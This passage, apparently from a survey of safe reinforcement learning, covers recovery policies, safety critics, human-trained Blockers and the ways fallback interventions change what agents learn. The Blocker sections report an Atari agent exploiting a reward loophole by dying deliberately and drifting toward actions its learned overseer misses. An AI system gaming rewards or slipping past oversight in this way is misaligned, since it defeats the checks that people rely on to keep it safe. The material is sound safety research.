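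The remaining violations show two weaknesses. In the block task without moving obstacles, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so it either acted badly or took over too late. On the real robot, it was not in control during any violation, which means the critic had failed to detect the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a human supervisor when recovery is hard to learn. This could help in the block task, but not when the critic fails to detect the danger.

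### What each kind of demonstration teaches

A recording of a successful insertion shows how to insert a plug but contains no jam, so a network trained on it alone has no example of how to free one. A recording of a failure shows how the jam happens but not how to escape. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, therefore collect three sets of demonstrations:

| Demonstration | What it contains | What it trains |
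|---|---|---|
| Task | Successful, though not necessarily efficient, attempts | The agent's initial policy and the failure predictor |
| Recovery | Ways to avoid or escape near-failure states | The recovery policy |
| Failure | Actions that lead to a failure | The failure predictor |

The failure predictor is a learned model that simulates the agent's policy a few steps ahead and adds up the predicted violations. In simulation, the researchers used 20 task trajectories, 120 recovery trajectories and 20,000 to 200,000 recorded steps containing failures. They produced the failures by adding noise to the initial policy's actions, so the examples would resemble mistakes the agent was likely to make later. For a real robot arm, operators needed 10 to 20 minutes to record each kind of demonstration by remote control.

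Two comparisons test the parts separately. Each figure is the average number of training episodes with a failure that would need human help, over a million steps:

| Simulated task | Full method | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
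| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The recovery demonstrations helped most with the rolling ball, where planning led to more than twice as many failures. The differences in the vase task are too small to be convincing, given how widely the results varied between runs. A hand-written program produced the recovery demonstrations in these simulations, so the comparison does not measure how well people demonstrate recovery.

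Across three tasks on the real arm, the method reduced failures by an average of 73% compared with the same learning algorithm without protection. Each training run lasted only 50 episodes.

Li and colleagues also prove that replacing risky actions can improve learning, but the proof assumes that the recovery policy chooses a safe action with high probability in every state. This assumption is false in states with no safe action left, and it is the very property a user would want to verify.

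### SEVI: recovering when the critic is unsure

A safety critic can be confidently wrong about situations that its training data do not cover. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, address this with a critic that also estimates how well the data support its prediction. They tested it on three tasks:

- In simulation, a robot pulls the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack.
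- Also in simulation, a robot carries a square nut to a peg without dropping or jamming it.
- A real robot arm inserts a USB plug into a slot on a motherboard, without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard.

People collected data for the recovery policy by steering the robot by remote control from near-failure states back to safer ones, recording 150 trajectories for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task. The agent's own policy started from 50 successful demonstrations. The critic was trained on separate recordings of failures, and a person marked when each failure began in those from the real robot.

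For each proposed action, the critic outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the uncertainty is

β / (ν(α − 1)),

where ν measures the amount of evidence behind the prediction. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. In the USB task, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Suppose m is −1, which gives a risk of 0.27, and that α = 3 and β = 1. With strong evidence (ν = 10), the uncertainty is 0.05 and the agent's action goes ahead. With weak evidence (ν = 1), it is 0.5, so the recovery policy takes over despite the low predicted risk.

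Shithil and Liu compared SEVI with SERL, a software package for training real robots, and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. They also tested SAC with a penalty for violations, and a recovery method whose critic predicts only risk. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training and the final success rate in the USB task:

| Method | Unsafe: blocks | Unsafe: nut | Unsafe: USB | Success: USB |
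|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
| SAC | 298 | 467 | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with penalty | 281 | 410 | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery with ordinary critic | 220 | 358 | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

The uncertainty threshold halved the number of unsafe events in the USB task and raised the success rate. The benefit was much smaller in the nut task. The last three methods in the table all use the same recovery policy, so the experiment shows the value of better deciding when to use that policy, but does not show how much the human demonstrations contributed.

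Each USB training session lasted three hours, so even with SEVI the robot had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. This rate may be acceptable for a cheap plug, but not for a machine working next to people. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI does not guarantee zero violations.

The critic averaged 2.6 ms per action in the USB task, on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. An ensemble of five critics, which estimates uncertainty from how much they disagree, took 8.2 ms. Either would normally fit within the robot's 100 ms control period. SEVI's speed would matter more on a faster robot or a smaller computer.

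SEVI's switching rule also requires the critic to finish its evaluation. Under a strict deadline, the recovery action would have to be the default until it does, as with any unfinished check.

### How behaviour cloning limits the recovery policy

SEVI trains its recovery policy with TD3+BC, a combination of the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 and behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to copy demonstrated actions. The reinforcement learning part rewards actions that the safety critic predicts to be low-risk. Training uses only recorded data, because experimenting near a failure could damage the robot.

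A program that learns only from recordings can estimate the value of actions that nobody demonstrated, but it cannot check those estimates because it never tries the actions. If it searches for the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to choose one whose value is overestimated.

Suppose people freed a jammed plug by pulling it back at 2 cm/s, and the program wrongly estimates that pulling faster is always better, with the value rising by 0.1 for every additional cm/s. Without behaviour cloning, the policy would learn to pull at the robot's maximum speed. In simplified form, TD3+BC instead looks for the action a that maximises

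w · Q(a) − (a − 2)²,

where Q(a) is now the estimated value of the action and w sets its weight. With w = 10, the best speed is 2 + 10 × 0.1/2 = 2.5 cm/s. The policy can improve slightly on the demonstration but stays close to it.

The penalty does not set a hard limit. If the estimated value rose ten times as steeply, the same formula would give 7 cm/s. The penalty also applies only during training, in states that appear in the recordings. When the robot reaches a state unlike any of them, nothing keeps the network's output close to what a person would do.

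SEVI also uses one critic to decide when recovery is necessary and to train the recovery policy. If the critic underestimates the risk of a state, SEVI may not trigger a recovery there, and the recovery policy may even learn to steer towards that state. Behaviour cloning reduces this danger if the demonstrators avoided the state.

### Safe sets built from successful demonstrations

An agent can also learn from demonstrations where it is safe to go, and early work on autonomous helicopters used them to avoid dangerous exploration. In a 2005 method by Abbeel and Ng, which García and Fernández cover in their survey, a human pilot flies first, and a program learns a model of the helicopter from the recorded flights. The program then finds a policy that works well in the model, tests it in flight and adds the new recording to its data. The method does not require random actions, but it provides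 no separate fallback if a policy fails in flight.

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2019) uses successful demonstrations in place of an invariant set. Its safe set contains the states from which the robot has previously completed its task, plus every state within a chosen distance of them. At each step, a planner simulates many sequences of actions with a learned model and discards those that do not end in this set. The robot may leave the set as long as it has a plan to return. New successes enlarge the set, so the robot can gradually improve on its demonstrations.

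This approach resembles a predictive safety filter, whose plans also end in a safe set, but here the set has not been proven safe. Suppose the rover once stopped safely from 1.9 m/s at 0.5 m from the obstacle, and the safe set includes every state within a chosen distance of 0.1 m from that one. The set then includes the same speed at 0.4 m from the obstacle, where even full braking cannot prevent a collision.

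Thananjeyan and colleagues used their method to speed up knot tying on a surgical robot, starting from 100 demonstrations. The robot succeeded in more than 75% of its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour, and in all 20 trials after training. Two other learning algorithms almost never tied the knot. The researchers acknowledge that the planner makes frequent control decisions difficult. The method would therefore need its own fallback under a short deadline.

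Measuring the distance between states does not work well for camera images, because two similar images can show very different situations. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compresses each image into 32 numbers and trains a network to estimate whether the state belongs to a successful attempt. A state also scores higher if the next state looks safe, so that the states in a failed attempt are not all counted as unsafe.

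In a simulated task of pushing three blocks, the safe-set method succeeded in 65% of training episodes, compared with 47% for a version of Recovery RL. But it violated constraints more often, in 11% of episodes compared with 5%. The paper's explanation for Recovery RL's fewer violations is that an agent that makes little progress spends less time near the dangerous states. In a simpler reaching task, the safe-set method succeeded more often and violated constraints less often.

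A more recent approach defines the set by what the robot's camera can see. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations using camera images. The method generates artificial views from positions near the demonstrated paths and keeps the positions from which the goal is visible and resembles what the policy's vision network was trained on. A recovery controller then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that should keep the robot inside this set.

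On a real robot arm, success rates in uncluttered scenes rose from 55–70% to about 85%. The researchers' "execution guarantee" is only that the policy will reach its own best success rate, which may be well below 100%. It also assumes that the robot can move in any direction and that nothing new blocks its view of the goal. The formula for the recovery controller appears to contain a sign error. As printed, it would allow the robot to leave the set at the boundary but not to turn back.

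### Where learned fallbacks fail

A policy that copies demonstrations is most reliable in the states that the demonstrators visited. A small mistake may take it to an unfamiliar state, where a larger mistake is more likely. If the policy has a 1% chance of leaving the familiar states at each step, it leaves them in about 10% of ten-step recoveries and 39% of fifty-step ones. Recovery policies therefore have an advantage over policies for whole tasks, because a recovery can be short. However, the learning agent's actions determine where the recovery starts, and they can lead to dangerous states that the demonstrators did not anticipate.

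One remedy is to train the recovery policy in a simulator from deliberately varied starting states. *SafeExplorer* (2026) does this for simulated walking robots, rewarding the policy for staying upright rather than making progress. The learning agent can still put the robot in positions that training didn't cover, such as lying face down.

Critics have the same difficulty with rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 steps, a set of 20,000 recorded steps contains about two examples of it. A fallback cannot help if the critic does not trigger it, and in Shithil and Liu's tests, SEVI's critic missed 8% of unsafe trajectories in the block task, 34% in the nut task and 18% in the USB task. When they changed the surroundings, for example by moving cables or shifting the camera, it missed 27%, 52% and 43%. It was still the most accurate critic overall in these tests.

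*Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a critic to predict the smallest safety margin during a recovery. A separate rule prevents the critic from classifying a state as recoverable if the robot is already violating its required margin. This rule can catch the most obvious errors, but it cannot detect a state that looks safe now and will lead to a collision. The paper also states that its training method does not establish a barrier-function condition for the critic.

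Demonstrators can also disagree. Suppose a plug is stuck between two ports, and half the demonstrators free it by moving left at 4 cm/s while the other half move right at the same speed. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average velocity, which is zero. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually refining random noise, can represent both choices. But it usually has to run its network several times per action, so it loses some of the speed that makes a learned fallback attractive.

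### Testing a learned fallback and adding a verified one

A designer can test a recovery policy statistically without knowing how it works. As with simulated backup policies, it takes about 300 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the policy fails less than 1% of the time. The 20 successful knots in the SAVED experiment show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, at the same confidence level.

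Such a test is valid only if the trials start from the kinds of states where the recovery policy will have to act. *SafeExplorer* recommends collecting states where the agent is about to fail and measuring how often the recovery policy rescues it. In experiments with a walking robot, this rescue rate predicted how useful the policy would be during learning, but the policy's own training score did not. The test has to be repeated as the agent changes, because a new policy may get into different kinds of trouble. The recovery policy also has to stay fixed. Li and colleagues freeze theirs before the agent starts learning, but Recovery RL keeps updating its recovery policy, which makes earlier test results less relevant.

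Proving that a recovery policy is safe is harder. Software can calculate bounds on the actions a small network will choose across a range of states, and reachability analysis can then work out where those actions lead. Reachability analysis requires a reliable model of the machine and its surroundings, however, and learned fallbacks are often used because no such model is available. If the policy takes camera images as input, the proof would also have to cover every image the robot might see.

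A more practical option is to back the learned recovery policy with a verified failsafe controller. The recovery policy's action, like the agent's, must pass a safety check, and the failsafe controller acts if it does not. Bastani's model predictive shielding allows an unproven recovery policy on this basis. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) applies a similar principle to diffusion policies, using a safety filter designed to keep the robot's motion consistent with its planned path.

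In contact-rich tasks, the verified controller may be able to enforce only some of the safety rules. Engineers know the shape of the USB robot's arm and where the forbidden areas are, so they could prove that the arm can always stop before entering one. A limit on motor torque could help bound the force on the plug. Neither measure would free a jammed plug or keep the other robot from dropping its nut, so the learned policy would still have to handle those problems.

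## Human intervention and models trained to imitate it

Besides demonstrating recoveries in advance for a learned fallback, a person can watch an agent while it learns and step in when it is about to do something dangerous. The person judges whether the agent's action is unsafe, as the safety function φ does, and supplies the action to execute instead, as the replacement function ψ does, but offers no proof for either. These two jobs can also be split. Someone who presses an emergency-stop button only makes the judgement, and the machine's brakes supply the action.

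Human judgement is most useful for dangers that engineers can recognise but not write down as a formula. Its main weakness under a deadline is that it is slow.

### Reaction time and the control period

Simple reaction time is the shortest time in which a person can respond to a signal, for example by pressing a key when a light comes on. Francis Galton measured visual reaction times below 190 ms in young people in the nineteenth century (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015, *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*). Recent large studies found longer times, partly because computers add delays. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* cites averages between 200 and 600 ms, with standard deviations of up to 100 ms. With a control period of 100 ms, the rover executes two to six more actions before an average person responds.

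Deciding whether an action is dangerous takes longer than responding to a light, and took 0.8 s per observation in the video-game experiments described below. If the agent accelerates until the person brakes, as in the earlier switching examples, a rover initially moving at 2 m/s needs 1.16 m to stop when the person takes 0.2 s to respond, 2.84 m for 0.6 s and 3.86 m for 0.8 s.

These figures still assume an average response, but a fallback controller needs a known maximum time, and people sometimes take much longer than average because they are tired or distracted. A person can therefore act as a live fallback only if the machine stays recoverable for several seconds or can safely wait for an answer, as a paused simulation or a parked robot can. Even then, an automatic fallback has to take over if no answer comes. If the machine needs a decision every 100 ms, people have to give their judgements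 beforehand, and a program has to apply them.

### Training a Blocker

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, treat the person as part of a program that sits between the agent and its environment. In their example, an agent moves around a grid with lava pits. If it tries to step into the lava, the program keeps it in place and gives it a large negative reward. They also show that imperfect knowledge can be enough. If a person can estimate the value of every action to within β, and the program blocks only actions whose estimated value is more than 2β below the best estimate, it never blocks the best action, and every action it permits is at most 4β worse than the best. With an error of 10, it reliably blocks a fall that is 200 worse than the best action. The paper states the 4β limit for the agent's whole future, but the proof covers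 only a single mistake. An agent that makes one at every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 400 with the same error and γ = 0.9.

Abel and colleagues wrote programs to play the human's part, because using real people would have taken too much work. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used real people and then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to take over from them. They tested the method on three Atari games, in three stages:

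1. In the human oversight phase, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours and blocks catastrophic actions. The program records each state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
2. The game pauses while the Blocker learns to predict the person's decisions. The researchers then choose the score above which it blocks an action, aiming for no missed catastrophes even at the price of some false alarms.
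3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays in place permanently, since the agent may try a dangerous action again later.

Two of the researchers watched the agent. At 0.8 s per observation, 4.5 hours yields about 20,000 labelled examples. Handing over from the human to the Blocker solves the speed problem because the Blocker, like a learned recovery policy, does a fixed amount of computation for each decision. The Blocker for Pong was tiny, with two image-processing layers of four filters each and two further layers of ten units.

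The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer did not have to be good at the game:

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | Always "Up" |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The agent's action without "Fire" |
| Road Runner | The player dies on Level 1 | The agent has to choose again |

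The first two schemes suit a deadline because the replacement is available as soon as the Blocker rejects an action. Both depend on knowing the game, for example that "Up" always leads away from the forbidden zone, or that a player who does not fire cannot hit a barrier. A robot arm rarely has a single command that is right everywhere, although a lookup table, which Saunders and colleagues also suggest, could store a different command for each situation.

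The time needed to choose again varies, because the agent may propose several bad actions in a row. The program never blocks the action with the lowest danger score, so at least one action is always available. An Atari joystick allows at most 18 actions, so a program could meet a deadline by scoring each one once. This doesn't work for continuous motor commands, which can't all be listed. Even the action with the lowest score may be catastrophic, as in the corridors in Snake.

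### Where the Blocker failed

The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the player can die in many ways and because dying can raise the score. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more points than it would on Level 2. The first Blocker prevented the usual version of this exploit, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate then rose almost to the level without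 oversight, presumably because the Blocker's training data contained few similar examples.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight. At the lowest rate, ten million frames would still contain about 1,000 deaths.

Even a Blocker with a low miss rate can let a catastrophic action through if the agent takes many actions. Suppose one in every 10,000 proposed actions is catastrophic and the Blocker misses 1% of these. A robot that acts ten times a second proposes a million actions in about 28 hours. On average, 100 of them are catastrophic and the Blocker misses one. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 63%.

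If the Blocker also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, it stops about 10,000 of them along with 99 catastrophic ones, so 99% of its interventions are unnecessary. Lowering the threshold to catch the one remaining catastrophic action would cause more false alarms.

This calculation treats the miss rate as fixed, but the rate depends on which actions the agent proposes, and those change as it learns. Suppose the Blocker blocks 99 of the 100 catastrophic actions because they resemble its training examples, and misses one that doesn't. The agent gains nothing from blocked actions and gradually stops proposing them. If the missed action earns a reward, as dying did in Road Runner, the agent proposes it more often. Suppose each round of training halves the number of proposals of the blocked kind and doubles the number of the missed kind. After three rounds, a million proposals contain about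 12 of the first and 8 of the second. The Blocker intervenes less because the agent attempts 20 catastrophic actions instead of 100, but the miss rate has risen from 1% to 39% and the number of catastrophes from one to eight.

This can happen even if the agent has no information about the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues compare the agent's exploration to a random search for inputs that the network misclassifies. If the missed action reduces the agent's reward instead, training discourages it, but only after the agent has caused some accidents. One remedy is to bring the person back for further oversight phases as the agent's behaviour changes.

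### The cost of human labour

Saunders and colleagues estimate the oversight time C as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 s × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours.

The ratio ρ was low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, so a safer agent takes longer to oversee. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, the estimated time is at least a year, since an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges.

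Reliable testing would take even longer. In the example with one catastrophic action in 10,000, reducing the expected number of catastrophes per million actions from one to 0.01 requires a miss rate of 0.01%. As with simulated backup policies, confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 examples, here of catastrophic actions. At 0.8 s per observation, a person would need more than seven years to collect them. Even if the researchers had kept all 120 Pong examples for testing, they could have shown only that the miss rate was below about 2.5%.

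The person can save time by setting up situations where the danger is likely to arise. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to hide to the left of the leftmost barrier, and the researchers estimated that they would have to watch for 70 hours to see it shoot at the other two barriers, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, changed the agent that generates the Blocker's training examples. Their agent learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, which gives the Blocker more varied data than an ordinary learning agent does. A person blocks actions for at most 1,000 steps, or about 13 minutes at 0.8 s each. In a small island world where the agent must not step into the water, a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps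 from this agent classified 89% of test actions correctly, compared with 78% for one trained on an ordinary agent's data.

The new Blocker improved on the old one mainly by raising fewer false alarms. In the paper's figures for the four sizes of training set, it caught an average of 98% of the dangerous actions, compared with 98.5% for the old one, although the paper claims that it caught more on average.

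During training with a Blocker, the planning agent had 22 catastrophes on the island, while the ordinary agent had 157. In a second grid world, the planning agent had 7 and the ordinary agent 54. Part of this difference comes from the planning, since the planning agent also had fewer catastrophes without a Blocker. The Blocker had caught every dangerous action in the small island test set, but this evidently did not carry over to training, where the agent still ended up in the water 22 times.

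### Checking imagined futures

A Blocker that evaluates one action at a time can intervene too late for a machine that needs several steps to stop. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines the Blocker with a learned model of the agent's motion. Before each action, the program simulates the agent's policy for up to ten steps. Four separately trained Blockers estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each simulated step, and the program averages their estimates. If the average at any step reaches a threshold, a model predictive controller takes over. It uses the learned model to search for a promising sequence of actions and executes the first one.

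The arrangement resembles model predictive shielding, with learned parts in place of the known model and the proven invariant set. It also makes the overseer's work easier, because they only have to mark states in which the agent touches an obstacle, and the model predicts which earlier actions lead there. Labelling took about 0.1 s per example, for a total of three hours on the simpler tasks and five on a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers also started some runs near the obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent kept producing examples.

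In one version of a test task, a puck could stop within one step, so checking one step ahead was enough. In the other, it needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed. A Blocker without the simulation handled only the first version, while the full method had almost no catastrophes in either. The second puck covers a distance of 0.25 in ten steps at full speed and needs about 0.15 to brake, so a ten-step check leaves enough room. The designer has to know in advance how many steps are enough, and Xu and colleagues list this choice as a limitation.

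Averaging the four Blockers has a drawback. The threshold was 0.96 in the puck tasks. If three Blockers are certain of a catastrophe and the fourth gives it a probability of 0.8, the average is 0.95 and the action goes ahead. A more cautious rule would block an action if any one of them objected. The controller also uses the Blockers' estimates to choose its replacement, so they share the weakness of SEVI's single critic. (The printed formula adds the catastrophe probability to the score that the controller maximises, which would reward danger. This is presumably a sign error.)

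For each replacement, the controller evaluates 3,200 sequences of ten actions, or 32,000 predicted steps for every motion model it consults. The number is fixed, so an engineer could measure how long the search takes, but it requires far more computation than sending "Up". Under a short deadline, this controller would need a simpler fallback of its own.

### People who take over real robots

Researchers now often let a person intervene while a robot arm is training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu, et al., 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator takes control whenever the robot needs correcting, using a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in all directions. The robot learns from these corrections and from its own attempts. It learned to do tasks such as assembling a motherboard almost perfectly in 1 to 2.5 hours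 of training.

The low-level controller also protects the robot when the operator is slow to intervene. Luo and colleagues write that this controller must be safe enough for the robot to explore with random actions. In tasks that involve contact, it limits how far the commanded position can move ahead of the arm, which keeps the forces low. The limit applies in real time whether or not the operator reacts, so a slow response usually leads to a failed attempt rather than a broken robot.

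*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people perform the two jobs. Eight participants, all familiar with remote control, each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 runs recorded about 200,000 steps. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and scored the interventions using its estimates of how far each state was from the goal.

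Participants tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress for a while. The robot's latest action had almost the same value whether or not they intervened. This may be partly because they were asked to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or getting nowhere. The pattern still means that the records contain few split-second judgements about single actions, which are what a Blocker needs to learn.

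A simple model that predicts an intervention whenever recent progress is too low found 61% of the real interventions in new data, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on the quality of the latest action did worse, finding 45% of interventions, with 11% of its predictions correct. The researchers built these models to simulate human supervisors, and they are adequate for that. They would be inadequate as a safety mechanism, because even the better one misses 39% of interventions.

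The replacement actions were mediocre too. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, and in 30% of takeovers the robot ended up further from the goal than it had started. The scores measure progress, so someone who carefully pulled the gripper back from a fragile object would have scored badly. Even so, these results do not support assuming that an action is a good replacement just because a person chose it.

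A handover can itself cause problems. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch between the robot's posture and the operator's can make the robot jump abruptly at takeover. The operator's aims of helping the robot learn and keeping it safe may also conflict. Under the guidelines in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), operators complete the first three to five episodes themselves, then let the robot explore until time runs out, even if it has gone badly off course. This helps the robot learn, but only if something other than the operator keeps it within safe limits.

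Recent systems automate most of the takeovers. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A scheduler learns when to leave control with the agent, when to steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and when to run a program written for the task. It periodically leaves the agent unassisted to see how well it copes. The results are averages over the five tasks:

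| | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps under human control during training | 54.03% | 0.77% |
| Success rate after training | 83.67% | 89.67% |

The robot still received help in 56% of its training steps, almost all of it automatic. Much of the human effort has moved into writing the task program. Without that program, the robot never succeeded in either of the two tasks used for this comparison. The six-point gain in success, measured over 60 test episodes per task, is less certain than the drop in human control.

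The remaining takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the agent could get into unsafe states. Automation therefore removed the routine corrections but left the operator to handle emergencies, where reaction time matters most. The operator still had to watch training sessions of 29 to 131 minutes to catch these emergencies.

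## What fallback actions do to learning

Reinforcement learning assumes that the reward and the next state result from the action the agent chose. When a fallback takes over, they result from a different action. Suppose the rover is again 0.6 m from the obstacle, moving at 2 m/s, and earns a reward of 1 for every metre it drives. The agent proposes to hold its speed, the check fails, and the failsafe controller brakes at 4 m/s². One control period later, the rover has driven 0.18 m and is moving at 1.6 m/s, 0.42 m from the obstacle. The reward of 0.18 results from braking, not from the action the agent proposed. The designer of the training program has to decide which of the two actions to record and whether to deduct anything for the intervention.

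### Four ways to record an intervention

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of *learning tuple*, a record of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. With a penalty of 0.1 for each intervention, the rover's step gives these records:

| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Hold speed | 0.18 |
| Adaption penalty | Hold speed | 0.08 |
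| Safe action | Brake at 4 m/s² | 0.18 |
| Both | Two records: hold speed, and brake at 4 m/s² | 0.08 for holding speed, 0.18 for braking |

The next state is the same in every record, 0.42 m from the obstacle at 1.6 m/s.

The naive record is accurate for the rover and its safety mechanism together, but not for the rover alone, which would have reached 0.4 m at 2 m/s if it had held its speed. Krasowski and colleagues describe this combination as a changed Markov decision process, in which every blocked action has the same consequences as the replacement action. An agent that learns from naive records therefore values a blocked action as highly as the fallback's action. If full braking is the best option at 0.6 m, the agent gets the same reward for proposing a dangerous action as for braking.

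The penalty breaks this tie. Braking now earns 0.18 and a blocked proposal earns 0.08, so the agent learns to brake by itself. The safe action record is accurate about braking but contains no information about holding speed.

If a safety check misses its deadline, the action counts as rejected, so a fixed penalty for rejections can punish the agent for a safe action that the computer was too slow to verify. The agent may then learn to avoid situations where checks take long, even if those situations are safe. A designer could prevent this by applying the penalty only when the check has finished and rejected the action.

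### Why the learning algorithm matters

Off-policy algorithms, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn from actions that another controller chose. They estimate the value of whichever action was recorded, so a record of the failsafe controller's braking is as useful as a record of the agent's own actions.

On-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. Suppose the rover's policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². At 0.6 m, only braking at 1.9 m/s² or more passes the check, so about 3% of draws pass. In the other 97%, the failsafe controller brakes at 4 m/s² instead.

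With safe action records, PPO treats these as 97 draws out of 100 at −4 m/s², a value four standard deviations from the mean. Each draw shifts the mean in proportion to

A · (a − μ)/σ²,

where A measures how much better than expected the action turned out, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. If braking was slightly worse than expected, with A = −0.1, the shift is proportional to −0.1 × (−4) = +0.4. The policy moves towards acceleration, and the check blocks its proposals even more often. In a genuine sample, draws on the two sides of the mean would largely cancel out. PPO limits the size of each update, but this does not correct its direction.

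Naive records suit PPO better because they contain the actions it sampled. Krasowski and colleagues expected this difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms and tested for it.

### Comparing replacement, projection and masking

Their benchmark has two tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and hovering a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor can move only in a vertical plane. The researchers trained DQN, TD3, SAC and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions, and repeated each configuration with ten random seeds. All the safety mechanisms used the same precomputed invariant set, so differences in the results do not come from different definitions of safety.

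None of the protected agents violated a safety constraint. On the quadrotor task, action replacement earned the highest average reward with naive records and altered actions far less often than projection did. Adding a constant penalty improved both methods, which then earned a higher average reward than agents trained without protection.

The main comparison used randomly sampled replacement actions. The table shows how the finished quadrotor agents performed with this kind of replacement, with the average score first (closer to zero is better) and the intervention rate in brackets:

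| Algorithm | Naive | Adaption penalty | Safe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

The results match the theory well. With safe action records, the safety mechanism still replaced more than 80% of PPO's actions after training. TD3 and SAC performed about equally well with every kind of record. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty where possible, and safe action records only for off-policy algorithms.

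Projection worked worst with naive records. It moves every blocked action to the edge of the verified set, so the agent gathers a disproportionate share of its experience there. The next state often has very few verified actions, as with the rover that brakes at only 1.9 m/s², and a few bad proposals in a row can leave almost none. With SAC, projection altered about half of the actions, compared with 5% for replacement. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, and the system then had to reuse an earlier solution or call a failsafe controller.

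The comparison is less fair to masking. Krasowski and colleagues had to devise a masking method for continuous actions, and it works only if the full range of actions and the verified set are boxes with the same centre. If the rover can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 4 m/s², the centre of its range is braking at 1 m/s². At 0.6 m, that action fails the check, so this kind of mask can't represent the verified actions. Even with this restriction, masking gave TD3 its best quadrotor score, −0.16. The intervention rate for masking measures the size of the verified set, so it is not directly comparable with the other two rates.

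Most of the unprotected agents were weak baselines. In the final quadrotor tests, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO without protection had violation rates of 94–96% and scored between −0.86 and −0.90, which means they had not learned the task. Discrete PPO learned the task without protection, with no violations in these tests and a score of −0.11, the same as its best version with sampled replacement. Protection therefore kept training safe and helped the struggling algorithms, but it did not improve discrete PPO's final performance.

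### A failsafe action or a random safe one

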